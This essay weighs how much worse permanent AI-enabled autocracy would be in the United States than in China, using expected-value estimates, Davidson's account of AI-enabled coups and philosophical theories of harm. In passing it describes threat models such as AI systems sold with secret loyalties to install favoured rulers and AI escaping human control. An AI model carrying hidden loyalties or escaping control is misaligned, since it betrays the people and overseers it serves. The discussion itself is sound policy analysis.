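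Amodei's ranking combines how likely abuse is with how bad it would be. China's surveillance and censorship are a reason to think entrenchment is more likely there, but they do not make the loss from it larger. Someone could accept the ranking and still think that entrenchment would cause a larger loss if it happened in the United States.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a detailed case for an American lead in AI. It argues that whoever builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, and that a Chinese lead could strengthen repression around the world. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, which are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects a race that close to make companies and governments less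 careful about safety.

Anthropic would profit from policies that held back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason for caution but does not refute the argument. A more serious problem is that neither scenario includes an American government that uses AI against its own citizens. Even the worse scenario is a close race rather than Chinese dominance, and Anthropic says the competition has no finish line. The gap between these scenarios is therefore much smaller than the 80-point gap between a democratic world and a world under the Party.

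In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery distinguishes the fear that China will conquer other countries, the fear that it will become so rich and admired that they copy its system, and the fear that its own regime will become impossible to overthrow. Panickssery considers the first fear unfounded and thinks Amodei is mainly worried about the third. If the Party only secured its rule at home, the world's loss would equal China's, which is 38 on the expected path. The much larger loss would occur only if China imposed its system on other countries or persuaded them to adopt it.

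### What the sceptics say

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post from April 2025, asks why a citizen of neither country should prefer AGI that serves the American government to AGI that serves the Chinese Communist Party. Several people replied that American courts, newspapers and voters could stop someone from using early AGI to concentrate power, and that the public would be more likely to hear about reckless decisions. One person expected China to share the wealth from AGI more equally. Another answered that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters would have several chances to change course before the long-term future was settled.

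The point about elections is persuasive because it does not require American leaders to be better people than Chinese ones, but it assumes that elections will keep working once AI is powerful. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, expects the foundations of democracy to fail by default, for much the same reasons as Garfinkel. thezvi also thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

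Foreigners have particular reason to care about that, because an American government could remain democratic at home and still dominate people who have no vote in its elections. Giving the world a value of 100 after an American victory assumes that foreigners get democracy too. If Americans kept their democracy but ruled everyone else as an ordinary autocracy would, most of the world would get 40. That is still better than 20, but for those people the advantage of an American victory would be only a quarter as large.

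Some sceptics see the Party's preoccupation with control as an advantage, because the Party might quickly stop an AI that threatened to escape human control. A contributor to *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* similarly doubts that the United States would be more willing than China to shut down a dangerous but profitable project. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* replies that a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, since the United States is ahead now, and that both countries would then race recklessly. An American lead could be large enough to allow a slowdown, though the United States might not use it that way. This dispute matters for deciding who should lead, but it concerns the risk that nobody controls AI, so it does little to show which permanent autocracy would be worse.

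The Chinese and American publics may also differ in ways that matter if a winner's values spread. In a survey discussed under the same post, about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed making people who "deserve" it suffer unbearable pain for ever, compared with about 10–14% of Americans. The number who agreed in both countries is more troubling than the difference between them, which is small. Online surveys on such abstract questions are also unreliable, and a permanent ruler need not share the public's views.

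*Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that it probably wouldn't matter much who won, because a ruler whom AI had made safe from revolt would have no reason to put opponents in camps. This is the earlier argument that secure rulers would be milder, and it has the same weaknesses. It applies to both countries, so it lowers the estimated stakes of the race without favouring either side.

### Whether an American lead would stay democratic

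An American victory helps democracy only if the United States remains one. Let *c* be the chance that an American victory ends in a permanent American dictatorship, and *k* the chance that a Chinese victory ends in a lasting democracy. Suppose that the winner's system governs the whole world and that the two dictatorships would be equally bad. The values are then:

- American victory: 100 − 80*c*
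- Chinese victory: 20 + 80*k*

The American victory is better whenever *c* + *k* is below 1. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson, whose report on AI-enabled coups appeared earlier, puts the chance of such a coup in the United States at roughly 10% over the next thirty years. He would put the chance of a coup at about 2% without AI. If *c* is 10%, an American victory has a value of 92. Even if *c* were 60%, a Chinese victory would need a 40% chance of producing democracy to match an American one, and a party that had just won the race would have little reason to give up power.

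This makes a strong case for preferring an American victory, but it depends on the two dictatorships being about equally bad. With *c* at 50% and *k* at zero, a Chinese victory would be better only if the American dictatorship were worth less than −60. Little evidence supports a difference that large in either direction.

A policy can help the United States win and still be a bad one. Davidson thinks a coup becomes easier when one project has far more powerful AI than everyone else, including other American companies. A lead shared among several companies would therefore be safer than the same lead held by one project. Merging all American AI development into a single government project could increase both the lead over China and the risk of dictatorship at home. Suppose a merger raised the chance of an American victory from 80% to 90% but raised *c* from 10% to 25%. With *k* at zero, the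 expected value of the world would fall from 77.6 to 74.

Amodei recognises the danger at home. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate uses of AI, and proposes new laws or even a constitutional amendment to protect civil liberties. But The Decoder points out that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy in the United States. Anthropic supplies its models to the government through Palantir, whose software immigration officers use to track down migrants. Limits on how the government uses AI lower *c* only if somebody can enforce them against a president who wants to violate them.

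Amodei would let democracies use some methods against autocracies that he would forbid at home, and he wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". If this worked and raised China's *p* from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected value of its future without entrenchment would rise from 58 to 70. An attempt that led to war or a puppet government could just as easily lower that value, and the threat of foreign interference gives the Party another reason to make itself impossible to overthrow.

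### From a coup to control of the world

Davidson counts the loss both ways in his interviews. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he says that a coup in the United States would be very bad because the country has democracy and checks on power to lose, while many past coups replaced governments that were already poor. Here he is comparing the government after a coup with the one before it. But when he imagines Xi using AI to cement his control while the United States stays democratic, he calls a China that remains a dictatorship indefinitely "a permanent loss for the world", which makes sense only if China might otherwise have become something better.

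The worst outcome Davidson describes goes well beyond one country. Someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the country leading in AI, then use that lead against every other country. The Cognitive Revolution interview explains how the lead could grow. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and about half of output worldwide goes to workers as wages. If American companies owned the AI that replaced those workers, they would collect much of what other countries now pay their own workers. Davidson expects this to raise the American share of world output above 50%.

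The result depends on how much work AI can do. If all foreign wages went to American companies, the American share would be about 62%. If only wages for mental work did, and mental work accounted for 30% of world output, the share would be about 47%. AI needs robots to do physical work, and Davidson thinks China is well ahead in robotics.

He thinks faster growth could then widen the gap. Economies have historically grown faster as they became larger, and he expects AI to restore that pattern. If the American economy doubled every ten years and a smaller one doubled every twenty, the United States would pull further ahead even with the same technology. He thinks the American share could plausibly pass 90% if the country kept sole control of the best AI.

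An American ruler with that much power could conquer other countries or arrange coups in them. Davidson's example is India, where the United States might sell AI systems with secret loyalties or give a favoured politician exclusive access to superintelligent AI. He treats this as one of several possibilities, and it depends on other nuclear powers failing to stop the United States in time.

In the two-country example, let *g* be the chance that American entrenchment leads to permanent autocracy in China too, and *h* the chance that Chinese entrenchment does the same to the United States. The world's losses are then:

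- American entrenchment: 62 + 38*g*
- Chinese entrenchment: 38 + 62*h*

If *g* and *h* are equal, spread across borders makes the two losses more alike. At 100%, either event leaves both countries permanently autocratic, so the losses are equal. American entrenchment becomes worse relative to Chinese entrenchment only if *g* is sufficiently larger than *h*. With *g* at 30% and *h* at 10%, the loss is about 73 from American entrenchment and 44 from Chinese entrenchment. If *g* is zero, Chinese entrenchment is worse only if *h* is above about 39%.

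While the United States leads in AI, *g* is plausibly the larger of the two. A Chinese lead would reverse that and could also reverse the ranking of the losses.

### How great powers change other governments

A great power can change how other countries are governed without ruling them. *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) examines records from the early nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth. It finds that liberal democracies are most common when democratic powers dominate the world and least common when authoritarian powers do, as under the Holy Alliance of European monarchies after Napoleon. Great powers support friendly factions in smaller countries, which changes who can win power there. Some 30% to 40% of countries were democracies between 1960 and 1990, and the share rose to almost two-thirds between the Soviet collapse and the end of the century.

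Gunitsky (2014), in *From Shocks to Waves*, argues that sudden shifts of power between leading states produced the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. His statistical tests support the claim that these shifts had an effect separate from countries' domestic conditions and the influence of their neighbours.

His later book, *Aftershocks*, describes three ways this happens, which Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues discuss in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (2019). A rising power can impose its system by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. It can reward countries that adopt its system, as the United States did through the Marshall Plan. Other countries may also copy the system because it seems successful, as admirers of Germany's economic recovery did in the 1930s. Waves of reform often collapse later because countries lack the institutions to sustain them.

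This evidence applies more to a victory in the AI race than to entrenchment, because if the Party became permanent without becoming more powerful, other countries would have no sudden shift of power to respond to. Edelstein also thinks the pattern may not continue, since nuclear weapons may make future changes in global leadership slower and their winners less obvious. But he thinks China's rise could lead other countries to imitate its authoritarianism, and permanent rule would give them longer to do so.

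American entrenchment would probably change more for other countries. It would turn the most powerful democracy into an autocracy, while Chinese entrenchment would preserve a government that other countries already deal with. Suppose the two countries' political changes are independent, with *p* at 0.7 for the United States and 0.3 for China. Without entrenchment, at least one of them would be a democracy 79% of the time. Chinese entrenchment would lower that to 70%, and American entrenchment to 30%. Other democracies could still resist, but most rich ones have relied on American protection.

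The United States has not always used its power to support democracy. Boix notes that both superpowers worked to install friendly governments during the Cold War, and Hyde and colleagues write that promoting democracy has not been a top American priority for most of the country's history. The United States is therefore less valuable as a democratic counterweight than its institutions at home would suggest.

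China already supports other autocrats. Anthropic asserts that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped them stifle dissent and entrench themselves. This is plausible, but Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and the claim does not show how many of those governments would have survived anyway. These exports also predate any permanent entrenchment of the Party, so the loss should include only the additional help that a permanent Party would give, including help after the point when it might otherwise have lost power.

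If every person counts equally, even modest effects abroad could change the ranking. Weighted by population, the loss at home was about 152 for China and 62 for the United States, a difference of 90. The rest of the world has about nineteen times as many people as the United States, so lowering the democratic share of their future by one percentage point would add 0.01 × 60 × 19, or about 11, to the loss. American entrenchment would be worse for the world if it lowered that share by about eight points more than Chinese entrenchment did.

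An effect that large is possible, given how much the number of democracies rose after the Cold War, but past waves of democracy and autocracy have been temporary. A change of 25 points that lasted thirty years would shift the average by 7.5 points over a century and by less than one point over a thousand years. To have a large effect over a thousand years, a permanent regime would have to keep pushing other countries towards autocracy for centuries, or help their rulers become permanent too.

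### The share that autocracies might keep

A rough way to estimate the total loss is to extrapolate from today's economy. Autocracies control perhaps 20% to 25% of world output, so a loose alliance of them might keep the same share of humanity's future. The alliance could last without conquering anyone if defence remained easier than attack, or if democracies thought that ending it was not worth the sacrifice.

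This extrapolation uses a frozen baseline for the whole world, which assumes that autocracies do not reform, democracies do not fail, and neither group outgrows the other. Chinese entrenchment would not change the estimate, because China is already in the autocratic share. American entrenchment would roughly double the estimate, to between 45% and 50%, by moving another quarter of world output into that share.

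The share of the future held by permanent autocracies also differs from the loss they cause, which depends on how that share would otherwise have been governed. Suppose the world's future would be worth 100 if all of it were democratic, and permanent autocracies held 22.5% of it. If that share would otherwise have remained under ordinary autocracy, the loss is 0.225 × 20, or 4.5. If it would have had China's prospects of democracy, with *p* at 0.3, the loss is about 8.6. If it would certainly have become democratic, the loss is 18.

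## Does losing democracy count for more than never gaining it?

Under the expected-path baseline, a democratic year that Americans lose counts as much as one that Chinese citizens never get. Many people would reject this, because a president who abolished elections would take away something Americans already had, while the Party would only withhold something Chinese citizens had hoped for. If each democratic year taken from Americans counted double, the American loss in the worked example would rise from 62 to 104, while China's would stay at 38.

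### Three accounts of harm

Philosophers disagree about what makes an event harmful. Hanna's *Harm* (2015) describes the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone overall if she would have been better off without it, in the possible world otherwise most like ours. Ben Bradley sees the account's attractions but rejects it, while Justin Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* answers five objections to it. The expected path applies nearly the same idea to a country, but averages over many possible worlds.

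A historical account instead defines harm as being worse off than before. It gives the same losses as the frozen baseline, so it counts losing a freedom for more than never gaining one. But suppose the Party had announced free elections for next spring, and a faction used AI to cancel them and rule forever. If life then went on as before, the historical account would imply that no one was harmed, which is hard to believe.

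On non-comparative accounts, which Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman defend, whether an event harms someone depends solely on whether it puts her in a bad state. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, uses life with a healthy body as the standard, so causing pain, injury, deformity or early death counts as harm whatever the alternative was. Applied to freedom, this is the fixed-standard baseline, which treats Chinese and Americans alike. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines comparative and non-comparative accounts, so that someone suffers a harm if she is either worse off or badly off. Both peoples would meet that test, but it provides no way to add the two kinds of harm together.

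### Taking something away

Bradley's objection to the counterfactual account of harm is similar to the question about China. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman seems only to have failed to give him a present.

Klocksiem replies that the answer depends on how close the better outcome was. We tend to see a harm when someone had to intervene to prevent that outcome, but only a failure to benefit when someone would have had to intervene to bring it about. By this test, ending American democracy is plainly a harm, while permanent Party rule in China looks more like a failure to benefit, unless reform was already near.

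Hanna agrees with part of this but points out that people can be harmed by losing a benefit before it reaches them. A thief who steals medicine on its way to a dying patient harms her, even though she never had it. Permanent AI rule seems closer to the theft than to the golf clubs, because it would block every later route to democracy in China.

Klocksiem has since proposed separating whether there is harm from whether anyone has done harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this proposal in *Doing Harm*. Even if the proposal worked, it would bear mainly on how much to blame the Party, and much less on how much Chinese citizens had lost.

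The golf clubs are also a poor analogy because they belong to Batman, who is entitled to keep them. A government that lets its citizens vote is not giving them a gift. If people have a right to govern themselves, the Party has wrongly withheld that right from Chinese citizens since 1949, and making its rule permanent would continue that wrong forever. An American president who ended elections would commit a further wrong by breaking his oath and the law. This is a good reason to condemn him more strongly, but it does not make the resulting regime any worse to live under.

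People's expectations are a better reason to treat the two countries differently. An American journalist who has criticised presidents under her own name for thirty years has a record that a new dictator could use against her. Her Chinese counterpart has probably been more careful. Americans have also chosen careers, joined parties and raised children on the assumption that they would stay free. These harms are real, but the estimate can include them directly by assigning a lower value to the regime's first few decades. Giving extra weight to losses in general as well would count them twice.

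Most of what institutions contribute also shows up in *d* or *p*. Courts and parties built over generations may make American democracy work better, which raises *d*, or make it easier to restore after a fall, which raises *p*. Someone might also value these institutions for their age, as people value an old cathedral, and burning down a cathedral does seem worse than never building one. But five hundred years later, the town that lost its cathedral and the town that never had one both lack a cathedral, and they differ mostly in their history.

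Giving extra weight to losses in general has a stranger consequence. *Worthless Harm-Prevention and Non-Existence* (2019), a blog post, describes a friend who is about to pick up a discarded lottery ticket worth millions, which a thief will immediately steal. The theft would cause him no distress, but it would harm him by depriving him of a fortune. Distracting him so that he never picks up the ticket would prevent that harm but do him no good, because he ends up without the money either way.

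Suppose a country has twenty years of democracy before AI makes it permanently autocratic, instead of twenty more years of ordinary autocracy. With the values from the worked example, those years add 20 × 60 = 1,200 to its history. If losing the next thousand years of democracy carried an extra weight of 50%, the penalty would be 0.5 × 60 × 1,000 = 30,000, and the country would have been far better off never becoming a democracy. Few people who value democracy would accept that conclusion. The obvious way to avoid it is to apply the extra weight only to the losses of people who had lived in a democracy.

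### Loss aversion and the reversal test

The feeling that losing democracy is worse than never gaining it may partly be a known bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews experiments in which people prefer an option because they already have it. In one, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had been given. This might only show that people become attached to their possessions, which need not be irrational.

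In a more relevant study, California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and only 5.8% preferred the reliable service. If people judge governments similarly, Americans may overrate the importance of already having democracy, and Chinese citizens who have never had it may underrate what they are missing. Their contentment would then be weak evidence that democracy is worth little to them.

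The wording of a choice can change what people choose. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that a safe programme would "save" 200, 72% of people chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when told that 400 would "die" under the same programme. "America loses its democracy" and "China never becomes a democracy" differ in much the same way, since both can describe a country that spends the next thousand years without elections.

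Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect this bias. If someone thinks that either increasing or decreasing a quantity would be bad, she has to explain why the present level is the best one, since most levels are not. For example, a person who doubts that more political freedom would improve China, but would not want China to have less, has to explain why the amount the Party now allows is the best one.

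She might have an explanation, since democratisation could bring years of disorder. Bostrom and Ord accept that the harm from a transition can justify leaving things alone. But that harm is temporary. If ten years of turmoil were each worth −50 instead of 40, the total loss would be 900 points. With democracy adding 60 points a year, fifteen years would make up for it.

Their double reversal test takes such costs into account. Suppose an emergency was about to make Chinese rule much harsher, and creating elected local assemblies with real powers would exactly offset the change. Most people would want the assemblies. Once the emergency passed, China would be freer than before it began, and hardly anyone would want to abolish the assemblies to restore the old level of repression. If so, the assemblies would probably have been worth creating even without the emergency.

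Most people who give extra weight to losses would welcome a democratic China, so neither test directly challenges their view. A different case challenges it more. If China had become a stable democracy in the 1990s, as Taiwan did, and a leader now used AI to make it permanently unfree, few people would accept this or think it a smaller loss for each citizen than the same event in the United States. Democracy therefore seems to be worth as much to Chinese people as to Americans, and the remaining reason to give its absence less weight in the real China is that people there do not yet have it.

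Someone could reply that having had democracy makes its loss worse. The reversal test cannot refute this, because it deals only with consequences, not with the wrong of taking something away, and Bostrom and Ord say that its verdicts become less definite for very large changes. But because the regime is permanent, the reply must also apply to people born centuries later. It implies that the regime would be a greater loss for a Chinese citizen born in 2300 if her distant ancestors had voted for a few decades than if they had never voted.

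### People who are not yet born

Giving extra weight to people who lose democracy affects the total less as the regime lasts longer, and this effect shrinks quickly because permanent rule would mostly affect people who were never free. Suppose the population stays constant and everyone lives to 80. Americans who were adults when the regime became permanent would then account for about 24% of the years Americans lived over the following century, but only 2.4% over a thousand years.

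In the worked example, 42 of the 62 points that the United States loses come from lost democratic years. Counting those years double for people who had been adults in a democracy would add about 10 points to the loss over a century and about 1 point over a thousand years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has a fairly strong reason to rate the American loss higher, though that reason almost disappears over the very long run.

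An American born in 2150 would know about free elections from whatever history the regime allowed, as would a Chinese citizen born that year. One could still say that the American people, as a nation that lasts for centuries, would lose their democracy, but a nation has no experiences apart from those of its members.

People born later also raise a deeper difficulty, the non-identity problem. In Harman's example, a society adopts a lax policy on radioactive waste for convenience, and later generations suffer birth deformities, burns and early deaths from cancer. But the policy also changes people's jobs and daily routines, which affects who meets whom and when they have children. The victims would never have existed without the policy. If their lives are worth living, it does not seem to have made any of them worse off.

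A permanent AI autocracy would change work, travel and marriage so much that almost everyone born in Ohio or Sichuan a century later would not have existed without it. On a strict counterfactual account, the regime would harm none of them unless it made their lives not worth living. On the historical account, it would not harm them either, because they would have had no better earlier state to lose.

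One response is that the regime is bad because it makes the world worse, even if it is worse for no particular person. The estimates of 62 and 38 already work this way, since *d*, *a* and *e* are values of whole futures, whoever lives in them. The non-identity problem therefore does not affect those estimates. But this kind of value gives no reason to care whether people's grandparents could vote, so the response does not support giving losses extra weight.

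Harman thinks it gives up too much, since the waste policy seems wrong because of what it does to its victims. She argues that causing serious pain or damage harms a person even if she would not otherwise have existed. On her view, a surgeon who cuts open a patient to remove a swollen appendix also harms him, but has stronger reasons to operate, because without surgery the patient would suffer more and die. The waste policy has no such justification, because future people would enjoy the ordinary benefits of being alive under either policy, and only the lax one would make them ill. Gardner (2014), in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, also argues that an act can harm the people it brings into existence.

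Harman's account applies easily to prison and torture, but less easily to a lack of political freedom. Her standard is the normal healthy state of a member of the species, and for most of history political freedom has not been the normal human condition. The standard for freedom would have to be a moral one about what governments owe people, and anyone who denies that governments owe people democracy could reject it.

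Under such a standard, the two regimes harm individuals equally, but the baseline matters again when Harman compares the alternatives. Without entrenchment, the American future in the worked example is democratic 70% of the time, so most people in it would escape the harm. The Chinese future is an ordinary autocracy 70% of the time, and many people in it would also fall below the standard, so the case for preventing entrenchment is weaker in China.

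### When someone else would have seized power

The counterfactual account also has a problem when one threat strikes just before another would have. In another of Bradley's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Unless the heart attack was more painful than the cannonball would have been, it made him no worse off, so the account implies that it did not harm him overall.

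An American president who made his rule permanent could use the same defence. Suppose that stopping him would leave a 50% chance that somebody else did the same thing later, with an equally bad regime. The American baseline would fall from 82 to 0.5 × 82 + 0.5 × 20 = 51, and the loss would fall from 62 to 31. If the second takeover was certain, the loss would be zero. The president has done no less wrong because he had a rival. (The chance that democracy would erode without a coup is already part of *p*, so this 50% covers only new attempts at permanent rule.)

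Tomlin (2022) connects cases like this with the non-identity problem. In both, people seem to be harmed, but it is hard to find an act that made them worse off. If two would-be autocrats were each certain to succeed if the other failed, each could truthfully say that his own plot made no difference, yet together they would deprive the country of the future it would have had without either plot.

Causal accounts avoid this by judging an event by what it brings about, regardless of what would have happened without it. On these accounts, the first autocrat did the harm because he caused the permanent regime, which seems right about responsibility. But a causal account still needs a standard for how bad the result is. *What it means for an event to harm* develops a version with a historical baseline, which would again make the American loss four times the Chinese one and would have trouble accounting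 for harm to people born later.

Another reply is that the two plots do the harm jointly. Derek Parfit had argued that we sometimes have to consider the effects of what people do together, and Hanna adopts a similar idea from Neil Feit. On this view, the heart attack is harmful in one respect, because it is one of a group of events that together deprived Batman of his future, although it is not harmful overall. The two plots would similarly share responsibility for the full 62. This is awkward if the second plotter never acted, and philosophers disagree about whether such groups can explain the harm. Parfit himself came to think that we never need to appeal to these joint effects, as he explains in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988).

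Both replies are more useful for assigning blame than for deciding what to prevent. Stopping only the first autocrat would gain 31, whether the harm is called causal or joint. The gain would be larger if the second autocrat were stopped too.

Suppose two would-be autocrats each have an independent 50% chance of success. If nobody stops either, the country has a 25% chance of escaping both, and its future is worth 35.5. Stopping one raises this to 51, a gain of 15.5. Also stopping the other raises it to 82, a further gain of 31. Because stopping one autocrat makes stopping the next more valuable, a safeguard that works against everyone, such as military AI that refuses illegal orders from any leader, could be worth far more than defeating one politician.

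The same arithmetic can make protecting China look less worthwhile than it is. If stopping Xi left an 80% chance that a successor would entrench himself, it would be worth only 0.2 × 38 = 7.6. Preventing every such attempt would still save the full 38. A small gain from stopping one leader may therefore mean only that the plan is too narrow.

### Are the oppressed penalised twice?

Any baseline that depends on a country's prospects can be criticised as unfair, because the Party's repression is partly why China's prospects are poor. Measuring a smaller loss for China seems to penalise its citizens for already being oppressed, and to let the Party benefit from having oppressed them.

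An example from Alastair Norcross sharpens the second complaint. Bobby Knight is so furious at a philosopher that he would dismember him, but he uses his anger management training and only chokes him. On the ordinary counterfactual account, the choking benefited the philosopher, because he would otherwise have been dismembered. Hanna replies that if Knight acted freely, choking and dismembering are two ways of carrying out the same basic intention, to hurt the man. On Hanna's view, the right comparison is therefore with a world where Knight doesn't try to hurt him.

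The Party's ordinary repression and permanent AI rule could likewise be two ways of carrying out one intention, to keep power without the people's consent. On Hanna's rule, the baseline would then be a China whose rulers did not try to keep power by either method. The Party could not lower that baseline by pointing out that it would otherwise have relied on police and censors. If that China spent three-quarters of its future as a democracy, roughly the success rate of transitions that insiders or elections brought about, its loss would be 65, slightly more than the American 62.

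That figure is a reasonable measure of the harm the Party is responsible for, but it overstates what AI entrenchment adds because it includes damage that ordinary repression would have done anyway. Hanna makes a similar distinction in defending the counterfactual account, which identifies harms but does not determine how much they matter morally.

China's loss of 38 describes how much permanent AI autocracy would change the country's future. It does not mean that a Chinese citizen has a weaker claim to freedom than an American, or that the oppression she already suffers is acceptable. The charge of unfairness would be justified if people used the smaller Chinese loss to decide what Chinese citizens deserve. This is tempting because, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* notes, we tend to think that people are entitled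 to seek damages only if they have suffered some harm.

People who think the worst-off should come first can include that priority in the values without changing the baseline. If each point below the minimum of 50 counts double, the losses become 89 for the United States and 61 for China, and the ratio of the American loss to the Chinese loss falls from about 1.6 to about 1.5. The ratio changes so little because permanent AI autocracy would push Americans below the minimum too.
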